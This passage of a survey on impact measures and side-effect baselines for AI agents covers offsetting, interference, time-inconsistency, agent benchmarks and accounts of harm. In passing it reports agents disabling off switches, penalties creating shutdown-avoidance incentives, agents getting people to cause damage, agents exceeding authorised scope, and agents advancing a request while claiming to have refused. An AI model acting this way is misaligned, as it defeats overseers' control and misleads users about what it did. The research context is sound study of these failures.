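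In the discussion of the post, Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the 2017 low-impact proposal, thought the example instead showed that an impact measure needs some information about what things mean, because a pedestrian's death is bad while a pigeon flying off the road is fine. Vika replied that the baseline should encourage the agent to undo either delayed effect, and that the deviation measure should assign the death a larger penalty. She later agreed that impact measures would probably need some information of this kind, which an agent might learn by observing how people have arranged the world.

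Another commenter, Adam Shimi, suggested comparing both possible outcomes with the present state. A death would then count as a larger change than a stopped car. Alexander Turner, who had introduced the stepwise baseline, liked the idea but objected that it would give an agent a strong reason to avoid being switched off. The agent is running now and could avoid shutdown, so letting people shut it down would count as a very large change from the present.

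### When should an agent undo its own work?

Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both offset the agent's earlier actions. People want the door closed because opening it was only a means of getting to the store. Saving the vase was the purpose of the task, so they don't want it put back on the belt.

For example, a person might ask a robot to open a window. If the purpose is to let a bird out, the robot should close the window once the bird has gone. If the purpose is to air the room, the robot should leave it open. The room, the bird and the available actions can be identical in both cases. All three baselines can be identical too, because a designer computes them from the state of the world and the effect of doing nothing, without using the person's purpose.

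The reward often leaves out the purpose of the task, though it could in principle supply this missing information. Lindner and colleagues point out that designers usually reward a sign that the task is complete, such as the vase being off the belt, rather than the consequence that motivates the task, which is that the vase does not break. Except in simple tasks, designers cannot reward every such consequence. The agent gains nothing from the unrewarded consequences and still incurs a penalty when they differ from the baseline.

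The stepwise baseline deals with unwanted offsetting by removing every incentive to offset, including the wanted ones, while the inaction baseline keeps them all. Neither distinguishes wanted from unwanted offsetting, and the proposed repairs are attempts to bring in that distinction from elsewhere.

### Rewarding the task for as long as it stays done

Vika prefers to keep the inaction baseline and change the reward. The designer rewards the agent at every step on which the vase is safe, rather than once for taking it off the belt. Putting the vase back would then end the rewards. She argues that a designer can't list everything an agent should leave alone, but can fairly be expected to say what the task should achieve.

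The size of the reward matters, as the six-step vase episode from the previous section shows. There, *β* was 10, and the inaction baseline gave a penalty of 40 for leaving the vase safe and 10 for putting it back. If the single reward of 50 is replaced with a reward of *w* for each step on which the vase is off the belt, leaving it safe yields 6*w* − 40, putting it back at step 2 yields *w* − 10, and never touching it yields 0. The agent rescues the vase and leaves it safe only if *w* is above about 6.7. In a longer episode the threshold rises towards 10, the full penalty for one step. If the rescue had other lasting effects, the reward would have to outweigh the penalties for those as well.

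Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent pursue the completed state regardless of the damage. Some tasks have no completed state, because the agent collects reward at various points during the task. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

The objection about shutdown is the most worrying of these, since some agents with an inaction baseline disabled their off switch in the grid-world tests. The objection about damage depends on how the designer weighs the damage against the reward. A large enough penalty would outweigh the reward, but setting it requires some idea of what the damage will be.

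### Resetting the baseline and tracing consequences

Where such a reward is impractical, Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a reward. After the rescue, the vase would already be off the belt in the comparison world, and the agent would do nothing further there. The agent would therefore be penalized for putting the vase back but not for leaving it alone. In the door example, the agent earns no reward until it reaches the store, so the door is still closed in the comparison world and the agent still has a reason to close it.

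This repair assumes that rewards are rare and that each one marks something people want to keep. If a designer adds small rewards for progress, the baseline restarts at each of them. With a reward at every step, it becomes the stepwise baseline again. Each restart also makes whatever else the agent has changed by then part of the new baseline. If the agent earned a reward just for stepping outside, the new baseline would include the open door, and the vase would be lost. Vika therefore keeps inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode, so that the agent is at least penalized for delayed effects it has already set off.

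Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to their effects. If a task has a definite goal state, its consequences are whatever the arrows from that state lead to. The agent must leave those consequences alone but may undo its other effects. In the vase world, an arrow runs from "vase off the belt" to "vase unbroken", so the agent must leave the vase unbroken. In the door example, the agent opens the door in order to reach the goal, so the open door is not a consequence of the goal and the agent may close it.

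Someone has to supply an accurate graph. Lindner and colleagues leave open how to handle tasks without a definite goal state. The goal can also have unwanted consequences. If lifting the vase off the belt also made the belt jam, the jam would follow from the goal state just as the vase's survival does, so the rule would forbid the robot to clear the jam.

Naiff and Goel consider using time as a rough guide. An agent could plan over a limited window and compare its plan with doing nothing throughout that window. It would have a reason to clean up after itself within the window, as with the door, but no reason to reverse older changes that people have come to rely on. The method misses delayed effects that occur after the window. It also permits unwanted offsetting within the window. Naiff and Goel think this may not be too bad, but the agent in the vase world can put the vase back within a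 few steps of saving it.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues start from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. For example, if the agent breaks a vase, it can't later put flowers in it. Their method gives the agent an extra reward for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. Each future task is to reach a particular state, and in their experiments every state is equally likely to be the goal. A goal that is *n* steps away is worth *γ*ⁿ, as in discounted reachability.

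On its own, this reward leads to interference. Krakovna and colleagues show it with a world of two states. If the agent does nothing, the world passes permanently from state 0 to state 1, but the agent can hold it in state 0. If *F*(0) and *F*(1) are the probabilities that each state will be the future goal, the agent has a reason to hold the world back whenever

$$F(0) > (1-\gamma)\,F(1).$$

With *γ* at 0.99, the agent stops the change unless state 1 is at least 100 times as likely to be the goal as state 0.

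To remove this incentive, they add a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, and an imaginary reference agent that has followed it since the start of the episode. Both agents then set out for the goal of the future task, and the real agent is paid only when both have arrived. If the real agent needs *n* steps and the reference agent needs *n*′, then in a world without chance events the task is worth

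$$\gamma^{\max(n,\,n')}.$$

If *γ* is 0.9 and the reference agent needs four steps, the task is worth at most 0.66. If the real agent needs six steps, the task is worth only 0.53, so the agent loses by making the goal harder to reach. If it needs only two, the task is still worth 0.66, so the agent gains nothing by making the goal easier to reach. If the goal involves sushi that the reference agent has let a person eat, the task is worth nothing whatever the real agent does, so the real agent gains nothing by taking the sushi away.

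This also gives a precise definition of an incentive to interfere: the agent has one if some policy would earn more than the baseline policy once the reward for the current task is removed. Krakovna and colleagues prove that their method creates no such incentive when the environment is deterministic. The proof uses the fact that max(*n*, *n*′) is never smaller than *n*′, so no policy can do better than the reference agent.

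In their version of the sushi world, the agent interfered in every episode without the baseline policy and in none with it. When a neural network estimated the future-task values, the baseline policy reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 incidents per episode. In four other worlds, which tested for side effects such as breaking a vase in the agent's path or pushing boxes into corners, the baseline policy did not change the results. The experiments support the claim about interference, but they do not test the conflict over offsetting because none of these worlds contained an open door or a vase to rescue.

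The future-task method also faces that conflict. It runs the baseline policy from the start of the episode, so it is a form of the inaction baseline. Krakovna and colleagues chose this so that the agent would close the door, and they rely on a reward for keeping the task done to stop the agent from putting the vase back.

Chance events cause another difficulty. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase. The agent should not stop the person, and it should not break the vase itself when no one walks in. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that the comparison should hold chance fixed, so that the person walks in either in both the actual world and the baseline or in neither. They do not know how to do this outside a simulation. Lindner and colleagues instead suggest averaging over outside disturbances, because in a chaotic world any two single histories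 soon diverge and the agent would be penalized for almost every action.

### Inconsistency over time

In a reply to Vika's post, Armstrong argued that the stepwise penalty also makes an agent time-inconsistent, meaning that it would give up some reward now to restrict its own later choices. Other parties could exploit such an agent by charging it for restrictions that don't help with its task.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A robot earns 1 for reaching a blue button. The deviation measure is attainable utility, with pressing a red button as the only auxiliary goal. That goal is worth 0.9ⁿ when the robot is *n* steps from the red button. The scale factor is 1, and the total of rewards and penalties is not discounted over time. The robot starts seven steps from the red button, comes within two steps of it on the way to the blue button, and finishes seven steps away again.

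Each step changes the value of the red-button goal, and the stepwise penalty is the total size of these changes. The value rises from 0.9⁷ = 0.478 to 0.9² = 0.810 as the robot goes in, then falls by the same amount as it comes out. The total penalty is 2 × (0.810 − 0.478) = 0.663, which leaves the robot with 0.337.

Suppose the robot can first lock itself out of the red button permanently, without using any time or losing any reward. This reduces the value of the red-button goal to 0, which incurs a penalty of 0.478. No later step changes that value, so the robot ends up with 0.522. It would give up as much as 0.185 in reward to lock itself out, even though it was never going to press the red button.

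Under the other baselines, the agent can also reduce its penalty by restricting itself. With the inaction baseline, the comparison robot stays seven steps from the red button throughout, and the penalties along the route add up to about 1.52, more than the task is worth. If the agent restricted itself so that the red button was always exactly seven turns away, the penalty would fall to zero. This is possible because attainable utility depends on the best the agent could do, so the agent can change the penalty by changing its options. A deviation measure that counted facts about the world, such as broken vases, would not give it this reason to restrict itself.

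One reader's reply to *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* questions whether a free action of this kind can exist outside the set of actions in the designer's model. The reader argues that if it does, the model of the world is wrong, which is a separate problem from a faulty reward. If the designer included the lock in the model, the agent would be formally consistent, because it would be choosing the most rewarding action, but it would still choose the lock. The post concludes that maximising a reward is not enough to make an agent consistent in practice.

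A robot that gives up a button it never needed has done little harm, so the inconsistency is less alarming than running a red light. But it means that the penalty can fall even when the robot's effect on the world hasn't shrunk. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* raises the related concern that a stepwise penalty may fail to capture the effects of agents that build other agents.

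### Work since 2023

Lindner and colleagues called offsetting an unsolved problem in 2021 and asked for a new baseline that would allow only desirable offsetting. Naiff and Goel still found shortcomings in all the standard baselines in 2023. One shortcoming, separate from offsetting, is that doing nothing (the no-op) can be unsafe. Later work does not appear to have resolved the conflict between the requirements.

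*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* gives two reasons for keeping the stepwise baseline: the agent is not penalized repeatedly for a single action, and it is never penalized for doing nothing. In the red-light example, the agent would therefore not be penalized for doing nothing, even though that kills the pedestrian.

According to *Small agents should know what their tools do*, research on language-model agents has largely dealt with side effects in evaluation, by testing whether agents take risky actions or recognise them. A designer can use such tests to find out that an agent left a door open, but not to determine which baseline would have made it close the door.

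*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) addresses who chooses the comparison. It proposes a system for pricing the side effects of an agent's actions. A contract specifies what counts, such as financial ledgers, databases and messages to third parties, and fixes the no-op for each situation in advance, so that the operator can't manipulate the price by picking a more favourable no-op after seeing it. But the system still compares each action with a no-op at the same moment, as the stepwise baseline does.

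*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* also compares an agent with a world in which nobody deployed it, but it evaluates both worlds by the designer's true preferences, and an impact penalty is meant to work without those. By that standard a rescued vase is a gain, so the agent has no reason to undo the rescue. The agent also has good reason to close the door before the wind breaks a vase, because the broken vase would count as a loss.

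## What counts as doing nothing?

Two of the three standard baselines use a world in which the agent does nothing, and "nothing" has at least four meanings. The agent may never have been switched on, or it may be running but output a no-op. It may follow a fallback policy that its designers consider safe, such as slowing down and stopping. Or it may do just what people expected, so that nothing unusual happens. In a grid world, these mostly give the same comparison world, because an agent that stands still harms no one and nobody reacts to it, but on a road they give very different ones.

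### Doing nothing at the wheel

Lindner and colleagues point out that inaction is usually safe for a cleaning robot but probably means a crash for an agent driving on a highway. This problem particularly affects the stepwise baseline, because its hypothetical inaction starts from the previous state, when the car is already moving. It also affects the inaction baseline if the agent took over from a human driver mid-journey.

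The four meanings give different results in an invented example where an agent drives a passenger along a winding road with a full cup of coffee in the holder. If the agent takes a bend too sharply, the coffee spills on the seat. Four facts count: the car is undamaged, the passenger is unhurt, the seat is clean, and the passenger arrives. A crash makes all four false. The deviation is the number of these facts that differ from the comparison world or, under the truncated difference, the number that are worse.

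| What "doing nothing" means | Comparison world | Smooth drive, truncated | Smooth drive, absolute | Coffee spilled, truncated | Coffee spilled, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never switched on, a person drives instead | safe arrival | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Never switched on, nobody makes the trip | passenger at home | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| No-op at the bend | crash | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Safe policy of pulling over | passenger at the roadside | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
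| What the passenger expected | safe arrival | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the baseline is a no-op at the bend, the truncated difference gives no penalty for spilling the coffee, because the crash would have ruined the seat anyway. Under the absolute difference, spilling the coffee lowers the deviation from 4 to 3, because a stained seat makes the outcome slightly more like the wreck. If the trip earns 100 and the scale factor *β* is 10, the agent scores 60 for a smooth drive and 70 for a drive with spilled coffee. When *β* is above about 33, it scores highest by not steering at all.

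Even the no-op depends on how a programmer connects the agent to the car. It could mean that the agent sends no new command, so the wheel keeps its last angle, or that it sends a command of zero, so the wheel straightens. On a long, even curve, the first keeps the car in its lane and the second takes it off the road. (In the red-light example, the no-op kept the car moving at a constant speed.)

Lindner and colleagues suggest replacing the no-op with a policy that experts know to be safe. They add that designing such a policy takes time and is not always feasible, and that this problem must be solved before impact penalties can be used in tasks that need continuous control. Pulling over, for instance, is a reasonable fallback on a road with a hard shoulder but a bad one in a tunnel. The policy's designer must therefore already know a good deal about which outcomes are harmful, even though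 impact penalties were supposed to reduce the need for that knowledge.

### A world without the agent

Armstrong and Levinstein used a comparison world in which the AI never successfully turns on, so they did not need a no-op. Their version still requires predicting what people would do without the AI. In the table, one prediction is that a person drives and the other is that the passenger stays at home, and the two give different penalties for the same smooth drive.

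Alexander Turner raised a similar difficulty in 2018 about an agent that is on but idle. He wrote that the developers would be more likely to conclude that the design doesn't work and try another one, whereas people tend to picture everyone shrugging and going on with their lives. The comparison world would then contain a different AI, perhaps with much larger effects. If the new AI resembled the old one, it would also simulate its own inaction, which would lead to more adjustments and another simulation, and Turner asked where this would end. Armstrong and Levinstein's word "never" rules out restarting the same AI, but not replacing it.

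### Inaction or expected behaviour?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, and Victoria Krakovna discussed which baseline best captures an agent's impact on a person. Krakovna at first thought stepwise inaction was the natural choice, while Shah proposed using what the person expected the agent to do. These baselines usually give the same result. For example, people don't expect a particular stranger to step on their foot or steal their wallet, and a stranger who did nothing would do neither.

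The stepwise inaction and expected behaviour baselines give different results for traffic. Shah argued that stepwise inaction uses a comparison world in which the other drivers fall into a coma at the wheel. Accidents everywhere would leave a person stuck in a huge traffic jam, so the other drivers have an enormous impact on that person just by continuing to drive. With expected behaviour, normal driving has almost no impact, while a driver who lost consciousness and caused an accident would have a large one. The expected behaviour baseline fits ordinary judgement much better.

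Krakovna agreed that the stepwise form had problems and replied that inaction could begin earlier, so that the other driver never leaves the garage. Shah objected that inaction has an obvious starting point in reinforcement learning, the start of the episode, but none in a human life. Shah also argued that if nobody leaves the garage in the baseline, its roads are always empty, and compared with that, every driver is constantly impacted by being unable to drive at 120 miles per hour.

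Krakovna replied that expected behaviour is also a counterfactual, since someone has to model how the world would have unfolded as expected. It also requires a lot of subjective information that may be hard to obtain. A person may not have a single expectation. Krakovna described feeling surprised at what someone did while part of her thought it had been predictable.

Shah accepted this. He meant his proposal as a prediction of what people would call impactful, and he had no firm view on the best baseline for preventing a catastrophe. He saw no clear way to put it into code, and he suspected that no natural baseline exists.

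An agent penalised for deviating from expected behaviour could also lower its own penalty by behaving badly often enough for people to expect it. For example, if passengers get used to a car that spills their coffee, spilling it no longer counts as a deviation.

### When other people react

An agent's actions also change what people do. If a robot pushes a vase to the edge of a table and a person then chooses to smash it, someone has to decide whether the broken vase counts as part of the robot's impact.

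Turner worked on this in 2018 under the name "clinginess", his word for interference. He began with a comparison between acting and doing nothing. Let $E(h, m)$ be the effects when a person behaves in way *h* and the agent follows plan *m*, and let $h_m$ be what the person does after seeing *m*. The simple comparison counts the effects in

$$E(h_m, m) \setminus E(h_\varnothing, \varnothing),$$

where ∅ stands for an idle agent and the backslash means "but not in". This charges the agent for everything the person does differently because of it. Turner's next version holds the person's behaviour fixed:

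$$E(h_m, m) \setminus E(h_m, \varnothing).$$

The person now acts in both worlds as if the agent had carried out its plan, so most of the reaction cancels out. The vase example is an exception, because the person can smash the vase only once the robot has pushed it. In the second world the robot has not pushed it, so the person fails to smash it, the vase survives, and the measure still penalises the robot for the breakage.

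In his last version, the agent simulates acting and not acting at each turn, and picks out the effects that occur only if it acts. It then counts only those that also occur in the actual outcome. Without this second condition, an agent that pushed a vase off a table and caught it would be penalized for a breakage that never happened. According to Turner, this version penalizes the agent for its own effects and not for the person's. It also appears to handle the open door from the previous section, since an agent that closes the door in time is never penalized for the vase. But the agent has to know its whole plan in advance and simulate it exactly.

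Turner found that with this solution, an agent that isn't penalised for people's reactions can get people to do the damage for it. The table shows both sides of the problem with invented penalties for an office robot. In one case, the robot's goal is to get a locked cabinet open. In the other, it delivers a lamp, and a colleague who likes the lamp then rearranges the whole office.

| What happens | Penalty if reactions count | Penalty if they don't |
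|---|---|---|
| Robot forces the lock itself | 5 | 5 |
| Robot persuades a colleague to force the lock | 5 | 0 |
| Robot delivers the lamp, colleague rearranges the office | 5 | 0 |
| Robot delivers the lamp and locks the colleague out | 1 | 1 |

The robot does best by locking the colleague out if reactions count, and by having the colleague break the lock if they don't.

The incentive to restrain people depends on assigning a figure of 1 to locking the colleague out. One reader replied to Turner that keeping people in stasis would itself be a very large effect, so a penalty that counts reactions might only teach the agent to avoid undue influence. Turner did not know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without giving the agent a strong reason to offset. One example in the discussion was an agent that deflects an asteroid that would have killed everyone. Everything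 the survivors do afterwards departs from the default, in which nobody is left to act, so the agent has a reason to reverse the rescue.

A narrower rule might penalize the agent only when it manipulates people. That requires a way to distinguish a robot that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase from one that does something ordinary, after which someone decides to break a vase. Turner asked for a way to draw this distinction without relying on values, but he did not have one. He had become more pessimistic about finding a concise solution that avoids difficult value judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

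### Saved states and lists of permitted changes

Turner was also working on an impact measure based on a list of permitted changes, which he called whitelisting. One objection was that such a list requires accurate knowledge of the task. Putting a vase on a conveyor belt may destroy it, but in a vase factory it may send the vase to the next stage of production. Designers of tests for software agents avoid this problem by preparing a separate list for every task.

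The usual method is to save the state of a simulated workplace, let the agent work, and compare the result with the saved copy. AppWorld, a simulated world of apps from 2024, was an early example and checked for unexpected changes, or "collateral damage". *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) applies the method to 224 tasks in copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. A program lists every record the agent added, deleted or altered. The agent fails if any change is neither on the task's list of expected changes nor in a field the test ignores. In one task, the user has two copies of a file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis and wants the agent to delete the misfiled one and tag the other. An agent that also deleted a third file would fail, even if it had done everything the user asked.

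This is a starting-state baseline, the kind that led to interference in the sushi world. It works here because each agent has the simulated workplace to itself, so the starting state and the inaction baseline are almost identical. The main difference is the clock. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, replayed the same actions on freshly prepared databases and found that only the timestamps differed. His test ignores a fixed set of timestamp columns. In a real office, colleagues would be editing the same calendar, and the comparison would attribute their edits to the agent.

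The people who build a test usually decide what belongs on the list, sometimes with help. For *Agent-Diff*, language models drafted the tasks, the expected changes and the forbidden side effects, and human reviewers then checked and revised the tasks. Khurdi's test has a damage specification for each of its 20 tasks. In one task, an agent may not advance a change request until an advisory board has approved it, so the correct behaviour is to stop. The altered field is easy to reset, but Khurdi treats the damage as irreversible because a reset does not supply the missing approval. In one model family, agents advanced the request while declaring that they had refused, so a grader who read only the transcript would have concluded that they did nothing.

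Other tests use a different reference or a looser list:

- *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final database with a "golden state" for each task, which is the result a correct agent should leave behind. Duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects count as extra effects.
- *AgentSkiller* (2026) compares the agent's changes with those of a model solution and tolerates valid extra operations, which the rule in *Agent-Diff* would reject.
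- *LegacyWorld* (2026) typically requires a failed run to leave the monitored files and records unchanged.
- *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) checks only that the requested result exists, so an agent that also creates a second record still succeeds. The researchers audited the agents' requests separately to find such changes.

An agent that sends one unnecessary but valid update could therefore pass two of these tests and fail the others.

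### What the user authorised

A second group of tests compares the agent's actions with what the user permitted. *Task Success Is Not Enough* defines collateral damage as

$$CD(\tau) = W(\tau) \setminus (A_{\text{explicit}} \cup A_{\text{implicit}}),$$

where $W(\tau)$ is the set of changes the agent successfully made during run *τ*, $A_{\text{explicit}}$ is the set of changes the user authorised, and $A_{\text{implicit}}$ is a small set of bookkeeping changes. Because the rule looks at every change along the way, it catches things that a comparison of saved states can miss. An agent that cancels the wrong meeting and then restores it may leave no trace in the final calendar, but it has made two unauthorised changes. Offsetting does not help it.

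If a request is ambiguous, no change is authorised and the agent should ask before making one. Agents made a change anyway in 38.8% of runs on such tasks. Over all 2,211 runs, 15.2% included an unauthorised change. Counting only changes visible outside the workplace halves that rate to 7.6%, even though the agents' behaviour is the same.

The researchers wrote the authorised sets and then asked three outside annotators to check them. Where there was a clear majority, it matched the test's verdict on 72 of 78 changes, but some changes had no majority. Of 13 tasks that the researchers considered ambiguous, the annotators agreed on only 10 that the agent needed to ask.

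Any measure based on changes to the world has trouble with actions that only read data. A banking agent asked to "check my balance" might also fetch the user's transaction history, which changes nothing in the database. In *OverAct*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measure this excess by dividing the number of tools an agent used by the smallest number it needed. The average ratio ranged from 1.18 to 2.39 across seven models. Vague requests produced far more excess than precise ones, even though both versions of a request required the same minimal set of tools.

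Two trained annotators chose these minimal sets by reading each request literally. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that people can apply the rule consistently, but not that the rule is right. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a request's literal scope from what the user would prefer and what company policy allows, and they measure only the literal scope.

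It also matters whether the agent can see the list. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless jobs, such as tidying a folder that contained both rubbish and the only copy of some passwords. When the prompt spelled out the authorised scope, Claude Code, one of the agents, never exceeded it. When the researchers removed only that statement, it exceeded the scope in 17.1% of runs. They had set the scope in advance in both cases, but in the second the agent had to guess it.

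Users could write the rules themselves. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tests this with a scripted day in which an agent takes 18 actions. The researchers still decided which 7 of these were overreach. One was reading the user's bank activity to help with a travel budget, which some users might have welcomed.

Deciding after the run also has difficulties. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* argues that nobody can foresee every side effect, such as an extra item in a shopping cart, so its evaluation system checks for them afterwards in a separate pass. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) notes that an automated judge may treat background information as part of the agent's permission when a human would read the request more narrowly.

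The baseline is even less certain once an agent has done damage and has to repair it. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, describe an agent that installs a malicious software update. It could stop the harmful process, remove the update, restore a backup or wipe the disk, and each choice leads to a different "safe state". Their model assumes that an outside classifier has already labelled every state as safe or harmful. When pairs of annotators compared recovery plans, they agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (kappa = 0.15). Li and colleagues conclude that recovery involves value trade-offs with no single correct answer.

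### A default fixed by contract

In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, the pricing system from the previous section, Hao-Hsuan Chen uses the no-op only to determine which actions need a price. The price itself comes from a comparison with a "safe default" written into the contract, the action that serves the same purpose while committing the operator to as little as possible:

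| Intended action | Safe default |
|---|---|
| Send an email | Save a draft |
| Execute a trade | Make a simulated trade |
| Pay an invoice | Prepare the payment for approval |
| Delete a database table | Log the proposed deletion |

The toll for an action *a* with safe default $a^0$ is

$$c(a) = \rho(L_a) - \rho(L_{a^0}).$$

Here $L_a$ is the loss if the agent takes action *a* and then continues under a fixed policy, and *ρ* turns that uncertain loss into a single measure of risk. The agent has a budget for tolls, and if an action's estimated maximum toll exceeds the remaining budget, the system blocks the action, replaces it with the safe default or asks a person. With a budget of 200, for example, an agent could send two emails with a maximum toll of 95 each, but not a third.

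The operator is not allowed to choose the default after seeing the toll, because a riskier default makes the same action look safer. Suppose that sending an email to all customers has a risk of 100 and saving a draft, the default, has a risk of 5. The toll is 95. If the operator could afterwards change the default to sending the email to half the customers, which has a risk of 60, the toll would fall to 40.

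Fixing the default in advance does not show that it is correct. Chen does not claim that the toll is unique. The toll has a definite value only after the parties have fixed the default, the policy that follows it, the risk measure, the boundary within which they add up exposure, and the set of models used for prediction.

The agreed default is not always safe either. If the email warns of a gas leak, saving it as a draft might have a risk of 90 and sending it a risk of 10. The toll for sending it is then −80, which the system rounds up to zero because it does not reward actions that reduce risk. The default's toll is zero by definition, so the agent faces no toll whether it sends the warning or saves it as a draft.

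## What do definitions of harm compare with?

The parties to a contract can agree on a default before they put a price on an action. Without a contract, people who ask whether an action harmed someone still need something to compare the outcome with, because harming a person usually means leaving them worse off than in some other situation.

In an invented example, a patient's health is 60 on a scale of 0 to 100 and is getting worse. A doctor prescribes a drug, and the patient's health settles at 50. If the doctor hadn't prescribed this drug, she would have prescribed a better one.

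| Comparison | Health in the comparison | Result for the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Before the drug | 60 | harm of 10 |
| If the doctor had not prescribed this drug | 55 | harm of 5 |
| If the doctor had done nothing | 40 | benefit of 10 |
| If the doctor had used the best drug in the world | 70 | harm of 20 |

Comparing the patient's health with their earlier health corresponds to the starting-state baseline, and comparing it with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing corresponds to the inaction baseline. The most popular philosophical account of harm uses what the agent would really have done instead, which none of the three standard baselines does.

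### Accounts of harm in philosophy

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) calls the counterfactual comparative account the most widely accepted definition of harm. On this account, an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off had the agent not performed it.

The account has trouble when something else would have caused the same loss, which philosophers call the preemption problem. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses an example by the philosopher Ben Bradley in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so the heart attack left him no worse off, yet it plainly harmed him.

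The account also counts too much as harm. Suppose Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account counts this as harm. Most people would say that Batman only failed to benefit him. Bradley concluded that the notion of harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved notions.

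A temporal account compares the person's welfare with what it was before the action. It handles both examples, since Batman was alive before the heart attack and Robin had no clubs to lose. It has most difficulty when welfare was already changing. On this account, the drug in the table harmed the patient, who ended up worse off than before, even though it slowed the decline. The account also misses the harm when a thief intercepts a cheque in the post, because the victim is no poorer than the day before.

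Matthew Hanser's event-based account is similar to this view but more refined. A person suffers harm by losing some quantity of a basic good or by being kept from gaining one, which covers the cheque. Richens and colleagues object that the account doesn't attribute the loss to anyone. If an AI assistant manages a woman's investments and she loses money, the account doesn't distinguish a loss the assistant caused from one the market would have caused anyway.

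Daniel Immerman's "worse than nothing" account compares the outcome with what would have happened had the agent done nothing. Suppose a robber takes $50 from someone and would otherwise have taken $100. On the counterfactual account, the victim is $50 better off. Compared with the robber doing nothing, the victim is $50 worse off, which fits ordinary judgement. The hardest case for this account is an agent who does nothing when people rely on them. A lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown has done exactly what the comparison assumes, so the harm is zero by definition. (Whether such an omission is as bad as an action is a separate moral question.)

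*Harming in Context* (Alastair Norcross, 2005) argues that no single comparison is correct in every context, because people who say that an action harmed someone are comparing it with whichever alternative their conversation has made salient. If an employer pays a $500 bonus, staff discussing last year's $1,000 bonus can truly say that it left them worse off, while staff discussing a rival firm that pays no bonus can truly say that it left them better off.

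This explains why people's judgements shift, but it makes some disagreements hard to understand. If the two groups of staff argue about whether the employer harmed them, they seem to contradict each other, but on Norcross's view they do not. The employer also cannot work out what to pay by asking which bonus would be harmful, because the answer changes with the topic of conversation. Norcross can accept this because, as a consequentialist, he does not think harm is fundamental to deciding how to act, but a designer who wants a machine to avoid harm has to give harm that role in the machine's decisions.

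Another option is to define harm without a comparison. Elizabeth Harman proposed that causing someone pain, disease, disability or death is enough to harm them. Richens and colleagues reply that people can also be harmed without ending up in a bad state, as when someone wins the lottery and has half the money stolen but is still rich. They add that saying an action "caused" the pain usually reintroduces the counterfactual comparison.

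### A default action

Richens and colleagues make the comparison an explicit input. Their definition starts from the counterfactual account but replaces "had the agent not acted" with a default action that the user of the definition supplies, such as giving a placebo or following a hospital's standard policy. Leaving out background facts about the person, the harm of action *a* with outcome *y* is

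$$h(a,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,y)\,\max\big(0,\;U(\bar a,y^*)-U(a,y)\big).$$

Here $\bar a$ is the default action, $y^*$ is an outcome that action might have led to, and *U* is the person's utility, a number for how well off they are. The probability is the chance that the default would have led to $y^*$, given what actually happened. The formula counts only losses, so it is a truncated difference like the one in relative reachability. Benefit is the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

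The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Both treatments therefore have an 80% survival rate (for treatment 1, 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8).

Suppose survival has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0. The expected harm of an action is then the share of patients who die after it and would have lived under the default. In Richens and colleagues' model, the ability to recover unaided, resistance to treatment 1 and the allergy to treatment 2 are independent of one another, which gives the following figures:

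| Action | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 | Default: treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 |

Compared with no treatment, treatment 1 is harmless, because everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, from allergic patients who would have recovered without treatment. This matches Richens and colleagues' claim that doctors prefer treatment 1. If treatment 1 is standard care, withholding it has an expected harm of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, from patients who need treatment and would have responded to it.

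Harm and benefit are linked by a theorem. For any action and any default,

$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid a]-\mathbb{E}[U\mid \bar a]=\mathbb{E}[b\mid a]-\mathbb{E}[h\mid a],$$

where *b* is benefit. Compared with no treatment, treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. Both come to 0.3, the rise in survival from 50% to 80%. The default therefore affects how an agent ranks its options only if the agent weighs harm and benefit differently.

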